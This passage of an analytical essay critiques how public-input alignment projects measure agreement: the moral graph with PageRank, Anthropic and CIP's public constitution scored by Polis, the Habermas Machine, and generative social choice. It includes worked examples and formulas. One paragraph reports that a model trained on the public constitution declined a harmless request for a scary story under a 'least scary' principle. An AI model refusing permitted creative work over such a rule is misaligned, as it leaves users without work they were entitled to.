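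In *Introducing Democratic Fine-Tuning*, the Meaning Alignment Institute argues for even more caution about loops. It expects them when groups stop asking what is wise and start protecting their own interests, so that their votes point in opposite directions. It suggests removing the related arrows and erasing the related votes, partly so that a large group can't use the process against a minority. People would then settle the question by another method, and Klingefjord and colleagues mention ordinary voting or separate models for different users.

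These are sensible precautions when building a guide for a chatbot. But in a test of convergence, the contested pairs are evidence against the claim, and neither account lists them, even though two disputes about the girl considering an abortion would matter more than two about homework.

The 4% also covers only what remained after the process had dealt with disagreement in three other ways. According to Klingefjord and colleagues, the interviewer looks for a value behind each slogan, the software assigns values to different contexts, and GPT-4 looks for a third value that balances two conflicting ones. The team omits a conflict only when all three fail. We therefore can't conclude that participants agreed about 96% of what had divided them when they arrived.

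### About fifteen votes per arrow

Five hundred people judging three stories each can cast at most 1,500 votes, an average of 15 for each of the 100 arrows. If 11 out of 15 voters say yes, the usual margin of error gives a range of about 48% to 89%, so a single arrow is weak evidence about Americans in general.

The voters on an arrow weren't a cross-section of the sample either, because the software showed participants the stories closest in theme to their own card. Someone whose values were far from both cards probably never saw the story. The arrow therefore records what people with fairly similar concerns thought of the change, and may leave out those most likely to object to it.

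Now suppose that every voter has a 70% chance of saying yes, whatever the story. The probability that at least 8 out of 15 say yes is

P = Σ C(15, *k*) × 0.7^*k* × 0.3^(15−*k*), for *k* from 8 to 15,

which is about 0.95. Around 95 of 100 stories would win a majority even though nobody had compared the values.

The calculation doesn't show that participants voted that way, since genuine agreement among 15 voters would also produce majorities almost everywhere.

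We can learn a little more from the stricter rule in *OpenAI x DFT*. Suppose a substantial minority means at least a third, or 5 voters out of 15. If 30% of voters had thought the typical change was for the worse, nearly half the candidate arrows would have failed on direction. If 10% had thought so, only about 1 in 80 would have failed. The team dropped 2 of 71, so few voters can have said that these changes made someone less wise. Most voters may have agreed with the changes, or just seen no reason to contradict a pleasant story.

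The released votes could help distinguish between these explanations. If every story had the same 70% chance of a yes, the share of yes votes would still vary between arrows by chance, with a standard deviation of about 12 percentage points. Much wider variation, such as 14 yes votes for some stories and 5 for others, would show that voters were judging each story separately, though they might still be judging how well GPT-4 had written it.

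### How a value with few votes can win

The team used PageRank, the method on which Google built its search engine, to choose the winning values for each context. *The PageRank Citation Ranking* (1998), by Larry Page, Sergey Brin and two colleagues, explains it with an imaginary web surfer who clicks on links at random. A page's score is the share of time the surfer spends there. In the moral graph, the surfer moves along an arrow from one card to another that voters judged wiser. The score of card *i* is

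PR(*i*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*j*)/*L*(*j*),

where *N* is the number of cards, the sum covers every card *j* with an arrow to *i*, and *L*(*j*) is the number of arrows leaving *j*. The surfer follows an arrow with probability *d*, usually set at 0.85, and otherwise jumps to a random card. From a card with no outgoing arrows, the surfer always jumps, which the calculation treats as an arrow to every card.

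Suppose a friend asks for advice about signing a lease, and voters have compared four values that might guide the answer:

| Card | Yes votes for arrows to this card | PageRank score |
|---|---|---|
| Cheering her up | None | 0.125 |
| Telling her frankly what I think | None | 0.125 |
| Hearing her out | 14 from "Cheering her up", 13 from "Telling her frankly" | 0.338 |
| Helping her work out what she wants | 9 from "Hearing her out" | 0.412 |

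The first two cards have the same score, *x*. "Hearing her out" receives 0.85*x* from each of them on top of its own *x*, which makes 2.7*x*. It passes 85% of that to "Helping her work out what she wants", which also has its own *x*, for a total of about 3.3*x*. The four scores must add up to 1, so *x* is about 0.125.

"Helping her work out what she wants" wins with 9 votes, although "Hearing her out" has 27. Possibly none of the people who cast those 27 votes ever saw the winning card. If 15 people voted on the last arrow, changing two of the nine yes votes to no would have left it without a majority. The arrow would not have been drawn, and "Hearing her out" would have won.

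The result also depends on *d*. As *Axiomatic Characterization of PageRank* (2020) notes, this factor reduces the importance that a card in the middle passes on. In the example, "Hearing her out" wins if *d* is below 0.5. Klingefjord and colleagues don't report the value they used.

Klingefjord and colleagues want a card to be able to win this way because people learn better values over time, and they argue that averaging everyone's current values would discard that learning. They compare the alternatives to two ways of filling an unusual job. You could ask everyone in the world to vote for a candidate, or ask everyone to name the best person they know and then follow the referrals. *Emergence of Hierarchy in Networked Endorsement Dynamics* (2020) calls the principle behind referral-based rankings "transitive prestige", in which an endorsement counts for more when it comes from someone who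 ranks highly.

The Meaning Alignment Institute justifies counting indirect support with an example of three imaginary participants. Alice thinks Betty's value is wiser than her own, and Betty thinks the same of Carla's. Since Alice trusts Betty's judgement on this subject, we could count Alice as supporting Carla's value too. The institute acknowledges that counting only direct votes might make the result more legitimate, and proposes a setting for how far to follow such chains.

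In the trial, though, the arrow from Betty's card to Carla's came from about 15 people who had read a story about somebody moving on from Betty's value. They had similar concerns, but may never have lived by that value themselves. Alice has a reason to defer to Betty, whose value she admires, but much less reason to defer to them.

The argument also relies on transitivity, meaning that if B is wiser than A and C is wiser than B, then C is wiser than A. In the lease example, someone might agree with all three arrows and still think a frank opinion is wiser than helping the friend work out what she wants, because the lease is terrible and she signs tomorrow. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they assume some transitivity. They say it seems to hold for one step, based on the survey question about whether each card's position was fair.

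### Did expertise rise to the top?

Klingefjord and colleagues tested whether PageRank can find expertise without anyone deciding beforehand who the experts are. For the abortion question, their experts were the 60 people who said they had had or considered an abortion. They tracked the rank of "Informed Autonomy", the most common card from these experts' interviews, as more votes came in. The card rose to the top under PageRank but slipped slightly when ranked by direct votes.

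The two methods gave different results, and PageRank gave a higher rank to a value that people with relevant experience cared about. The paper's abstract says that the process "often" brings expert values to the top, but the team charts only this one. About 47 of the 60 interviews led to other cards. The woman in the published interview would probably count as an expert too, but her card, "Religious Adherence", lost to another.

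The team also doesn't report how often people without this experience voiced "Informed Autonomy". If they voiced it just as often, it was simply a popular value. A better test would check whether all 20 values from the 60 interviews ranked higher, on average, than the other values for the same question.

GPT-4's choice of stories may also have helped "Informed Autonomy" rank highly. PageRank raises a card when many stories lead to it, especially from cards that many arrows point to. The researchers could test this by ranking the cards using every story GPT-4 offered, ignoring the votes. If "Informed Autonomy" still came first, its success would reflect GPT-4's choice of stories more than participants' ability to recognise expertise.

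### Republicans, Democrats and a third value

The institute's boldest claim of convergence is that Republicans and Democrats both judged some third values wiser than their own. *OpenAI x DFT* reports many instances, but the researchers searched for them among individual voters. One Republican who judged value C wiser than value A and one Democrat who judged C wiser than value B were enough for a match, whatever the rest of their parties thought.

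Such matches are easy to find. Suppose five Republicans who voted for A read a story leading from A to C, and five Democrats who voted for B read one leading from B to C. If each reader has only a 20% chance of saying yes, the probability of at least one yes on both sides is

(1 − 0.8⁵)² ≈ 0.45.

With a 70% chance, it is over 0.99. A search of the whole graph would therefore find many matches even if most members of both parties rejected C.

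The institute also describes the graph as a bridging result, one that unites opposing groups, because it keeps only arrows whose direction few people dispute. But an arrow can pass without any support from one party. If ten voters say "wiser" and five Republicans say the new value is an unrelated concern, the arrow passes with a two-thirds majority, no votes for the opposite direction, and an entropy of only 0.9.

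The team dropped only two arrows, which is better evidence for the institute's view. If about a third of voters were Republicans and they had regularly thought a change was for the worse when others thought it was for the better, the team should have had to drop far more. Open partisan conflict over direction must have been rare, at least among the people who saw each story. This evidence doesn't show that both parties endorsed the same values, but it covers all the candidate arrows and doesn't depend on selected pairs of voters.

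Most arrows have too few votes to compare the parties, but the researchers could pool the votes on every change towards a supposedly shared value and report how many Republicans and how many Democrats called the change wiser. If large majorities of both parties did, the claim would no longer depend on finding one person from each side.

### A fair place in the graph

When participants saw their own card beside its two neighbours in the final graph, 89% agreed that its position was fair. Klingefjord and colleagues see this as an advantage over ordinary voting, in which only the winning votes contribute directly to the result. Participants could see that the graph included their value even if it didn't win.

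The paper's appendix restates this as 89% of people with a "less wise" value endorsing the winning value ahead of their own. The survey question differs from that description in three ways. The team asked it of all participants, including any whose card had come first. They showed each participant a neighbouring card, which might not be the winner. In the lease example, someone who chose "Cheering her up" would see "Hearing her out", not "Helping her work out what she wants". They also asked about the card's position, not which value the participant would now choose.

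The high share of participants who called their position fair probably wasn't due to including the winners. If a third of participants had cards at the top and all of them were satisfied, about 83% of the others must still have called their position fair. The difference between accepting a position as fair and preferring the value ranked above one's own matters more, because participants whose value ranked lower might reasonably have accepted the count without changing their minds.

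The team could have swapped the two neighbouring values for some participants and asked the same question, to find out whether people were judging the order at all. It could also have asked which of the cards they wanted ChatGPT to use with the girl considering an abortion. The woman whose card was "Religious Adherence" might have thought it fair that "Faith-anchored personal growth" ranked higher, given how others had voted, but still have wanted ChatGPT to direct the girl to the Bible.

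## How public votes become a constitution for an AI system

Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project (CIP) asked Americans to vote on rules for a chatbot, kept the rules with the widest support and trained a model on them. Like the moral graph, the resulting constitution contains little of what participants disagreed about. But the researchers published counts for most stages, so we can see roughly which stages removed the disagreement.

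Constitutional AI is Anthropic's method of training a model on a list of written principles. A model compares two possible replies and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace many of the ratings people would otherwise give. Anthropic's employees had written Claude's principles, borrowing from sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. Huang and colleagues wanted to know what would change if the public supplied the principles instead.

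### Recruiting, seeding and moderating

The survey company PureSpectrum recruited 1,002 adults to match the US population on age, gender, income and geography. To be invited, people had to report discussing generative AI with friends or family in the past month and reading news about it in the past four months. The team added these screening questions because people in the pilots had submitted spam and off-topic statements. Huang and colleagues assumed that the screening wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of ChatGPT by March 2023. But the screening required more than having heard of AI, so the participants were probably more interested in it than most Americans.

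The researchers started the vote with 21 seed statements of their own, to show participants what a suitable rule looked like. Seven came from ideas in Anthropic's constitution, and the researchers labelled eight as potentially controversial, including "The AI should prioritize the needs of marginalized communities". Huang and colleagues think the seeds probably made no material difference, because only the earliest voters were especially likely to see them.

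Comparing the seeds with the final constitution mostly supports this. Nine of the 21 seeds reappear among its 75 principles, alone or merged with other statements. All five of the uncontroversial seeds based on Anthropic's constitution got in, but none of the eight controversial ones did.

Participants submitted 1,127 statements. CIP alone moderated them, removing duplicates, nonsense, hateful or irrelevant statements, and requests that training on principles couldn't fulfil, such as keeping the model up to date with the news. This left 275, with about three quarters excluded from the final count. Many of the excluded statements were probably no loss, but CIP also removed a proposal to keep people with a criminal record from using AI, which might well have divided voters. In their 2023 account of the project, Huang and colleagues call some of the moderation decisions subjective and accept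 that reasonable people could disagree with them. They don't report how many statements were removed for each reason, so we can't tell from the total how much disagreement was removed.

### How Polis scores a statement

Polis first sorts voters into opinion groups. It places people who voted alike close together on a two-dimensional map, then uses a clustering algorithm to divide the map. In this case it found two groups.

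It then scores each statement by how well it did in every group. The Computational Democracy Project's *Group Informed Consensus*, a page from the nonprofit behind Polis, gives the formula as

score = Π (*A*₍g₎ + 1)/(*V*₍g₎ + 2),

where *A*₍g₎ is the number of people in group *g* who agreed, *V*₍g₎ is the number in that group who voted on the statement, and Π means multiplying the results for all the groups. Adding 1 and 2 sets the estimate at one half when nobody has voted yet, and makes little difference once many people have.

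Suppose one group has 800 people and the other has 200, and everyone votes on two statements:

| Statement | Larger group | Smaller group | Total in favour | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The AI should be pleasant | 704 agree (88%) | 176 agree (88%) | 880 | 0.77 |
| The AI should refuse to write children's homework | 784 agree (98%) | 120 agree (60%) | 904 | 0.59 |

The homework rule has 24 more supporters, but the bland one wins easily. Polis's designers intended this, because a simple count would let a large group impose its rules on a small one. But their method also lets a small group keep out a rule that nearly everyone else wants.

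The result depends on how the software draws the groups and how many it draws. The Computational Democracy Project's *Opinion Group* says there is no single right way to find them. A statement with 85% support in every group scores about 0.72 if there are two groups and 0.61 if there are three.

In *The Structure of Bridging*, Blair, de Raaij and colleagues (2026) object to relying on one fixed division, because people who vote alike on most questions may split along other lines on the rest. They also show that multiplying the groups' approval rates can reward lopsided support. For example, 60 people might approve a statement in a population divided into groups of 70 and 30. If 60% of each group approve, the statement scores 0.36. If everyone in the smaller group approves but only 43% of the larger group do, it scores 0.43, even though it lacks a majority in the larger group. Remesh, a similar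 platform, avoids this by using the lowest approval rate in any group.

Blair and colleagues propose dividing voters into those who approve a statement and those who don't, repeating this for every statement, and averaging over the divisions. In their tests, the resulting scores were much more robust to missing votes than Polis's. That matters here because a typical participant voted on only about an eighth of the 275 statements.

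### From scores to 75 principles

The scores had no natural cut-off, so the researchers counted the distinct ideas in Anthropic's constitution, found 95, and accepted the public's statements, starting with the highest-scoring, until they also had 95 ideas. They did this mainly to keep the two documents similar in length and density, because they knew that training worked with Anthropic's. The last statement accepted scored 0.723, which requires about 85% agreement in each group if the groups agree at the same rate.

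| Stage | What was left |
|---|---|
| Participants submit statements | 1,127 statements |
| CIP moderates | 275 statements |
| Researchers apply the cut-off | Fewer than 138 statements, containing 95 ideas |
| Researchers merge and reword | 75 principles |

The median score was 0.70, so fewer than half of the statements can have scored above 0.723, which gives the third figure. At most about 12% of the submitted statements therefore contributed to the constitution, though some of the rejected ones duplicated statements that did.

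Three researchers then merged similar statements by hand. For example, they combined "The AI should not say racist or sexist things" with two statements about racism and discrimination. Merging stopped an idea from counting several times just because several people had typed it. But as Huang and colleagues acknowledge, keeping the duplicates might have represented majority opinion better. Participants never voted on the merged versions. One participant's request for balanced information reflecting "both sides of the political spectrum" became part of a principle about "all sides of a situation".

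Finally, the researchers reworded the statements as instructions for comparing two replies. They based the principle "Choose the response that is least likely to control, rule, or lead humans" on three statements, including "AI should never control humans." The participant had proposed a ban, but the principle only favors the less controlling of two replies. Any rule would change in this way, because the training method works by comparing replies.

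Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, later gathered principles from several sources to study which work best. They used the 20 public statements with the most agreement and the 20 with the most disagreement, rather than the finished public constitution, which they describe as the researchers' modification of the public's statements.

### How the trained model differed

Huang and colleagues estimate that about half the concepts in the public constitution also appear in Anthropic's. Compared with Anthropic's principles, the public's put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often describe what the AI should do rather than what it should avoid.

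The team trained two small models that differed only in their constitution, one using the public constitution and the other the standard one. The models were almost equally capable, scoring 72.3% (public) and 72.4% (standard) on a broad knowledge test, and 85.6% and 85.2% on school mathematics. On a test for social stereotypes, the public model showed less bias in all nine categories, including disability and physical appearance. Huang and colleagues suggest that the principle on accessibility may explain the large improvement on disability. In their 2023 account, they call the overall difference in bias clear but small.

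According to the paper's abstract, the models did equally well on helpfulness and harmlessness. In the main text, however, the standard model scores 22 Elo points higher on harmlessness, which means it would win about 53% of comparisons. That difference is barely statistically significant, and the paper's table labels the same scores "harmfulness", which would reverse the result, so we shouldn't give the difference much weight.

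The models' replies show some effects more clearly than the scores. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why it wasn't, while the standard model replied that it had no view. But the public constitution also includes "Choose the response that is least scary", and the public model declined a request for a very scary story about death, which the standard model wrote. Few participants would have objected to a chatbot that isn't scary, but probably few were thinking of requests for scary stories when they voted.

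These results come from small models from 2023, and today's models are far more capable. The researchers also think they were probably wrong to use the same practice prompts for both constitutions, because some of the public's principles may have been unrelated to those prompts. They had no direct test of whether a model follows its constitution.

Kyrychenko and colleagues built a test that checks a trained model against each principle separately. Their models followed principles about what to avoid well, but followed those about what to do less well, even though positively worded principles had matched human preferences better before training. More than half of the public constitution consists of positive principles. If the same pattern holds for other models, training would instill less of the public's constitution than of the one written by Anthropic's employees.

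### What the agreement shows

The support for the 75 principles is not evidence that people agree about AI, because the researchers chose them because they had high support. If the scores of the 275 statements had been spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 76 would still have scored above 0.723, which is enough for a constitution.

The scores of all 275 statements are better evidence. Their median was 0.70, which means that roughly 84% of each group supported a typical statement. Huang and colleagues also calculated how divisive each statement was. This score is 1 minus the gap between the share who agreed and the share who disagreed, so an even split scores 1 and unanimity scores 0. The median was 0.25, a gap of 75 percentage points. They conclude that participants tended to agree on how chatbots should behave.

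That result holds for these statements, but moderation had already reduced the pool, and many of the remaining statements, such as those asking for an honest chatbot, have no serious opponents. Agreement was harder to find when a statement raised a familiar political question. Huang and colleagues give two examples of statements rejected because the groups disagreed, and both are seed statements. One would put the common good above individual preferences or rights, and the other would put personal responsibility and liberty above collective welfare.

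These two seeds are nearly opposites, so adding the shares who agreed with each would give a rough test of acquiescence. The votes are public, so anyone could run it.

Agreement between the two groups Polis formed is weak evidence that Republicans and Democrats agree, though Huang and colleagues suggest that public participation in AI could "transcend partisan divides". Polis grouped participants by their votes about chatbots, so neither group need resemble a political party. The researchers also didn't balance the sample by party, and they chose not to break down the votes by demographic group, partly to protect participants' privacy.

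Klingefjord and colleagues criticise the statements people agreed on as "arbitrary comments", a mixture of policies, goals and vague aspirations, and doubt that two people who agree with the same comment share a value. Their examples are poorly chosen, because only one of the six they list as shared values, about being unbiased and stating only proven facts, is recognisable in the final constitution. "The AI should not give advice" was left out for lack of support. A statement about correcting historical injustices was a seed statement written by the experiment's researchers, and it wasn't included either.

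But the final list contains better examples. Under three of its principles, the model should choose the response that is "most worthwhile", the one that is "most acceptable" and the one with "the most good qualities". Principles like these give a model almost no guidance, because it would already need a standard for what makes a response good. Another principle favours the response with the least jealousy towards humans.

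One possible defence of the method is that it never aimed to find shared values. Huang and colleagues define their aim as a model whose behaviour is consistent with the public's preferences for it, and people can agree that a chatbot shouldn't threaten anyone even if their reasons differ. This defence works for a rule that clear, but not for "most worthwhile", which is too vague to be much of a rule. Even clear rules can conflict, and the researchers left the model to settle those conflicts, so the public's agreement doesn't cover how they are settled.

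### Later constitutions and whether the lists match

If agreement on rules comes from the participants, separate groups of similar people should produce similar rules. No team appears to have tested this by repeating the whole exercise with new participants, seed statements and moderators. The repeat that Klingefjord and colleagues ran on Polis can't settle the question, because it began with statements from the original exercise.

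For *Community Models*, CIP gave several communities the same voting tool and scoring method, and each wrote a constitution for its own chatbot. Sri Lankan journalists wanted a model that knew local government and data protection law and could explain technology with local examples. Nigerian digital influencers wanted respect for the country's religious and cultural diversity, and local solutions before outside help. A group of people rebuilding their lives after long prison sentences wanted the chatbot to send users to a lawyer before a parole officer.

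These lists differ a lot, but so did the communities and what they needed a chatbot for, so the differences don't show that the method is unreliable. *Public Constitutional AI* (2024) would count them as a strength, because it argues that a constitution should reflect the particular commitments of the community that writes it, and expects different communities to write very different ones.

CIP also found that people easily agreed on broad ideas such as being fair or respectful, but had much more trouble saying how a chatbot should act on them. The communities made little use of their models. CIP thinks this was partly because people can tell an ordinary chatbot what they want. It now recommends the method for systems that individuals can't adjust, such as a hospital's.

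The way researchers ask can also change which principles they end up with. Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Preferences*, used a language model to turn people's written comments into principles, grouping similar ones and summarising each group. When people explained why they preferred one of two actual replies, their comments were mostly about directness and answering the question correctly. Comments describing what principles an AI should follow, written before people had used the models in the study, were more often about tone, fairness and safety.

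Bell and colleagues attribute the difference to what people were shown. Someone comparing two polite, harmless replies has no reason to mention harm, because the model already avoids it. The researchers therefore combined both kinds of principle, and 101 survey participants generally preferred the result to a constitution inferred from people's choices alone. But the difference also means that a list of rules depends partly on what people were asked. Participants in the 2023 exercise voted on general rules without seeing examples of a model's behaviour, which may be one reason they favoured broad principles.

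In Switzerland, the developers of the language model Apertus wrote a charter themselves before asking the public about it. *Apertus* (2025) reports that the 163 Swiss residents they asked largely agreed with every principle. That is useful to know before releasing a model, but the residents were responding to the developers' list and might have written a different one.

All these methods leave disagreement out of the final text or give it little room. In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) argue that a constitution which settles such differences in a single text has selected some of the public's views and "called the selection consensus". They would mark each provision as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the minority's version alongside the main one, with a record of who proposed it and why. A disagreement would qualify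 only if it survived informed discussion, concerned values rather than facts, and came from a recognisable part of the public. Under this scheme, the two seeds about liberty and the common good might both have stayed in the document.

Beltoft and colleagues have so far tested their proposal only in a computer simulation with 1,000 imaginary citizens and a committee of 50. The process withstood attempts by up to 55% of citizens to insert harmful rules, but half the committee were developers, whom the researchers assumed to be honest. The simulation tested resistance to sabotage and did not measure how often real people would agree.

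A proper repeat of the 2023 exercise would recruit two new samples of Americans and give each its own seed statements and moderators. Both lists would almost certainly include honesty and respect, so the overall overlap could look impressive regardless of the other results. Comparing statements near the cut-off, and checking whether the two samples rejected the same ones, would be more informative.

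## How an AI mediator writes a statement that a group will endorse

Participants in the constitution exercise could vote only on statements that someone had already written. An AI mediator writes new statements to suit the people who will judge them, so it may produce wording that none of them would have thought of. This helps a group that needs an agreed text, but it also makes the agreement harder to interpret, because the system is designed solely to produce agreement.

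### From private opinions to a group statement

The Habermas Machine consists of two language models and a voting rule. After group members write their opinions, the larger model drafts 16 candidate statements. Tessler and colleagues had trained it on earlier group statements that participants rated highly for quality. The smaller model, called a reward model, takes one member's opinion at a time and scores how much that member would agree with each draft. The software turns these scores into a predicted ranking for each member, and the voting rule combines the rankings to pick a winner. In the main experiments, the team ran this procedure several times per question, and members then voted on the winning statements by ranking them.

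The reward model learned from the rankings of earlier participants. The researchers split each ranking into pairs and fitted a Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability that a person prefers statement *x* to statement *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = 1/(1 + e^(*r*(*y*) − *r*(*x*))),

where *r* is the score a statement gets for that person. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a lead of one point means 73%. The training also used participants' ratings of quality, but nothing in it measured whether a statement was true or whether its supporters had the same reason for liking it.

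The voting rule, the Schulze method, compares drafts two at a time. A draft wins if it beats every other draft by a majority. Sometimes no draft does, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, treating each chain as only as strong as its narrowest victory. The team chose a rule of this kind because near-identical drafts don't split the vote. Under a simple count of first choices, a popular position that the model had drafted in five slightly different wordings could lose to a less popular one drafted once.

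### Three members and three drafts

Suppose a town is thinking of closing its high street to cars on Saturdays. Tom is in favour, because a van nearly hit his daughter there. Priya sells curtains and is against it, since nobody will carry curtains to a bus stop. Agnes likes the idea but can't walk far, and wants drivers with a disabled badge let through. The larger model drafts three statements:

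- A: Close the street on Saturdays, except to drivers with a disabled badge.
- B: Keep the street open and lower the speed limit.
- C: The street should be safe and good for trade, and any change should take account of people who can't walk far.

The reward model predicts these rankings:

| Member | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tom | A | C | B |
| Priya | B | C | A |
| Agnes | C | A | B |

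C beats A with the votes of Priya and Agnes, and beats B with the votes of Tom and Agnes, so it wins even though Tom and Priya each prefer another draft. All three could agree with C, but it leaves open whether to close the street. If the reward model had wrongly predicted that Agnes would prefer A to C, A would have won.

The members then criticise the winner. Tom complains that it avoids the question, and Priya writes that she could accept a trial if her customers could still drive in before ten. The machine might then use the opinions, the criticisms and the first winner to write: "We should close the street on Saturdays from ten o'clock for three months, let disabled drivers through, and then look at the shops' takings." All three might endorse this much more definite statement. Tom would still be thinking of his daughter, while Priya might endorse it because she expects poor takings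 to end the trial.

### The system of 2022

Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences*, described an earlier version, which many of the same researchers had built at DeepMind. It also drafted 16 statements and predicted each member's agreement, but it combined the predicted scores directly, without an election. If *u*₁ to *u*ₙ are the members' scores for a statement, its value to the group was

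W = [(*u*₁^(1−α) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−α))/*n*]^(1/(1−α)).

With α at 0, this is the average score. As α grows, the lowest score counts for more, until only the least satisfied member's score matters. For example, a statement that scores 6, 6 and 2 beats one that scores 4, 4 and 4 when α is 0, but loses when only the lowest score counts. In practice, the choice of α made no reliable difference to how much people agreed with the resulting statements.

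In their 2026 discussion of the Habermas Machine, Tessler and colleagues point out that adding up scores assumes we can compare the strength of different people's feelings, and that it may reward people who exaggerate. With rankings, Priya gains nothing by claiming that draft A would ruin her, since she already ranks it last.

The 2022 paper includes a statement that the researchers picked at random from those on divisive questions. Three people had given their opinions on whether speed limits should be lowered. Two thought the limits were mostly fine, though one of them wanted lower ones in built-up areas. The third wanted them lowered because fast driving pollutes the air and kills people. The system's statement begins with "We believe that speed limits are currently appropriate", followed by proposals for stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how speed affects fuel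 efficiency and pollution. It includes the third person's concern about pollution but not the proposal to lower the limits.

### How groups rated the statements

To compare the Habermas Machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to be the mediator. The mediators were not professionals, but the researchers trained them and promised a generous bonus for each statement that their group liked best. Neither the machine nor the human mediators got a round of criticism. The groups preferred the machine's statement to the human mediator's 56% of the time.

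The machine's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words against 105, and length affected people's ratings. When the researchers controlled for length, members still agreed more strongly with the machine's statements. Another 155 people, from outside the groups, judged the machine's statements clearer, more informative and better at expressing the majority's view. They saw no significant difference in whether a statement summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority.

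The AI's twelve-point lead over amateurs is modest, and it matters less for the question of convergence than how well the amateurs did. An ordinary participant with some training and no reward model could write a statement that the group liked almost as often, so the AI can't be the only source of the agreement. The task itself may also contribute, since both kinds of mediator were trying to write something that everyone would accept.

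In three experiments with 1,692 people, group members preferred the statement the machine had revised using their criticisms to the initial winning statement in 68%, 64% and 66% of cases. They might have preferred it only because it came later or because they had put work into it. The team therefore ran a further experiment with 245 people in 50 groups, in which everyone wrote criticisms and then judged statements generated with and without those criticisms. The groups ranked the statements based on the criticisms higher, even after the researchers controlled for length, so the content of the criticisms must have made a difference.

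Bakker and colleagues had found something similar when they silently left one or two members' opinions out of the drafting. The people they left out were more likely to disagree with the resulting statement. If the statements had been so bland that anybody would sign them, these people should have liked them as much as the others did. The statements evidently reflected the opinions used to draft them to some degree, though this doesn't show whether the members would apply the wording the same way in a concrete case.

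### What high endorsement can show

The researchers also removed parts of the system to see which mattered. According to the 2026 discussion, the simulated election (the reward model and the voting rule) contributed most to producing statements that groups endorsed highly. The reward model was small and already dated, but because the team had trained it on people's rankings, it did better than a much larger general-purpose model that was given only instructions.

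So much of the machine's success comes from selecting among drafts, which can raise endorsement without changing the members' views or values. If the appeal of the drafts follows a normal curve and the reward model predicts it perfectly, the best of 16 drafts will be, on average, about 1.8 standard deviations more appealing than a typical one. The best of 32 will be about 2.1 standard deviations more appealing.

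High endorsement therefore shows that the machine can find a text the members accept, but not that they share a value. Finding such a text is still informative if the text is specific. Many groups could agree that a street should be safe, but far fewer could agree on what hours to close it.

Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement need not express a single view. People may endorse it as a fair account of a "settled disagreement", which the group can use in later decisions. For example, Tom and Priya could both endorse "We agree that the street is dangerous, and disagree about whether closing it is worth the cost to the shops." In the 2026 discussion, Tessler and colleagues take the idea of common ground from linguistics, where it means what people accept for the purposes of a conversation without necessarily believing it.

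This is a good defence of the machine as a mediator, because a group that knows exactly what it disagrees about can go on to vote or bargain. But it makes endorsement weaker evidence that members' views converged. Members answered the question "do you personally agree with this statement?", and a yes could mean that they shared its position or that they thought it described their disagreement accurately. Someone could sort the published statements into those that take a side and those that report a division, then compare how strongly people endorsed each kind.

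### How much the minority counted

A system that maximises agreement might simply write down what most of the group thinks. To find out whether this one did, Tessler and colleagues used embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For each question they drew a line between a text in favour, such as "Yes, I agree. We should raise taxes", and a text against. They measured where each opinion and each group statement fell along the line, and treated the statement as a weighted average:

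position of statement = *w* × minority's position + (1 − *w*) × majority's position.

Minorities made up 29% of their groups on average. Their weight *w* was 0.29 in the machine's first statements and 0.36 in the ones it revised after the criticisms. By this measure, the first statements gave minorities at least their proportional share of the weight, and the revised ones gave them more.

The measure is rough, since the position of a person's written opinion had a correlation of 0.64 with the same person's rating of the issue. A higher *w* also doesn't necessarily show a concession, because a statement that avoids the question should fall near the middle of the line, which would give even a small minority a weight of about 0.5. The rise from 0.29 to 0.36 could mean that the revised statements included some of the dissenters' proposals, or that they were less definite. Readers would have to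 compare the first and revised statements to tell which.

### Several statements for several groups

*Generative Social Choice* (Fish, Gölz and colleagues, 2023) represents a group with several statements, so no single text has to satisfy everybody. To describe the views of 100 people in five statements, the method looks for a statement that 20 of them would rate highly, sets those 20 aside and repeats the search among the rest. As in the Habermas Machine, a language model writes the statements and predicts the ratings.

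The method assigns each person to one statement, with equal numbers for each. If the model's answers are perfect, the assignment has a mathematical guarantee. Whenever there is a possible statement that at least 20 people would all rate 5 or higher, at least one of those people is assigned a statement that they rate 5 or higher. The same holds for every other rating, so no group that is large and united enough to deserve its own statement is left out entirely.

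The researchers tried this on abortion in August 2024. From the written answers of 100 Americans, the method produced three clearly pro-choice statements, one pro-life statement, and one that expressed discomfort with abortion but wanted it legal in cases of special hardship. A new sample of 100 people rated all five. The researchers then matched 20 people to each statement so that the average rating was as high as possible. Eighty-four people had said that their matched statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", and only one had rated it below "well".

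Some of this satisfaction comes from matching people to statements they had already rated highly. But 84% of a sample felt very well represented by a document with contradictory parts. So the 89.1% who felt well represented in the moral-graph trial may not have agreed with one another.

Fish and colleagues also show why a single statement written for a group tends to be general. Their prompt specifies how many people in the group the statement has to please. The language model can match the views of a few people precisely if it is allowed to ignore the rest, but it looks for the lowest common denominator when the statement has to please everyone. A mediator designed to win the whole group's endorsement is close to that second case.

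A sequel with the same main title, *Generative Social Choice* (Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia, 2025), replaces the fixed number of statements with a limit on the total number of words. If nine people hold one view and a tenth holds the opposite, two statements of equal length would be misleading, so the method gives the majority view nine tenths of the words. Its guarantee also allows for mistakes by the model, weakening gradually as they get larger. In tests with GPT-4o on drug reviews and on a Polis discussion about improving a city, the method did better than four alternatives in every case.

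A set of statements could show whether people's views have converged, which a single statement can't. Fish and colleagues allow the same statement to appear more than once in a set, in case several parts of the population think alike. If people's views converged after reflection, a second set of five statements, written from their new opinions, should contain more near-copies than the first. If the second five contradicted one another as much as the first five did, reflection would have left the main division in place, however much people liked the statement assigned to them.

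### Whether a group should aim at agreement

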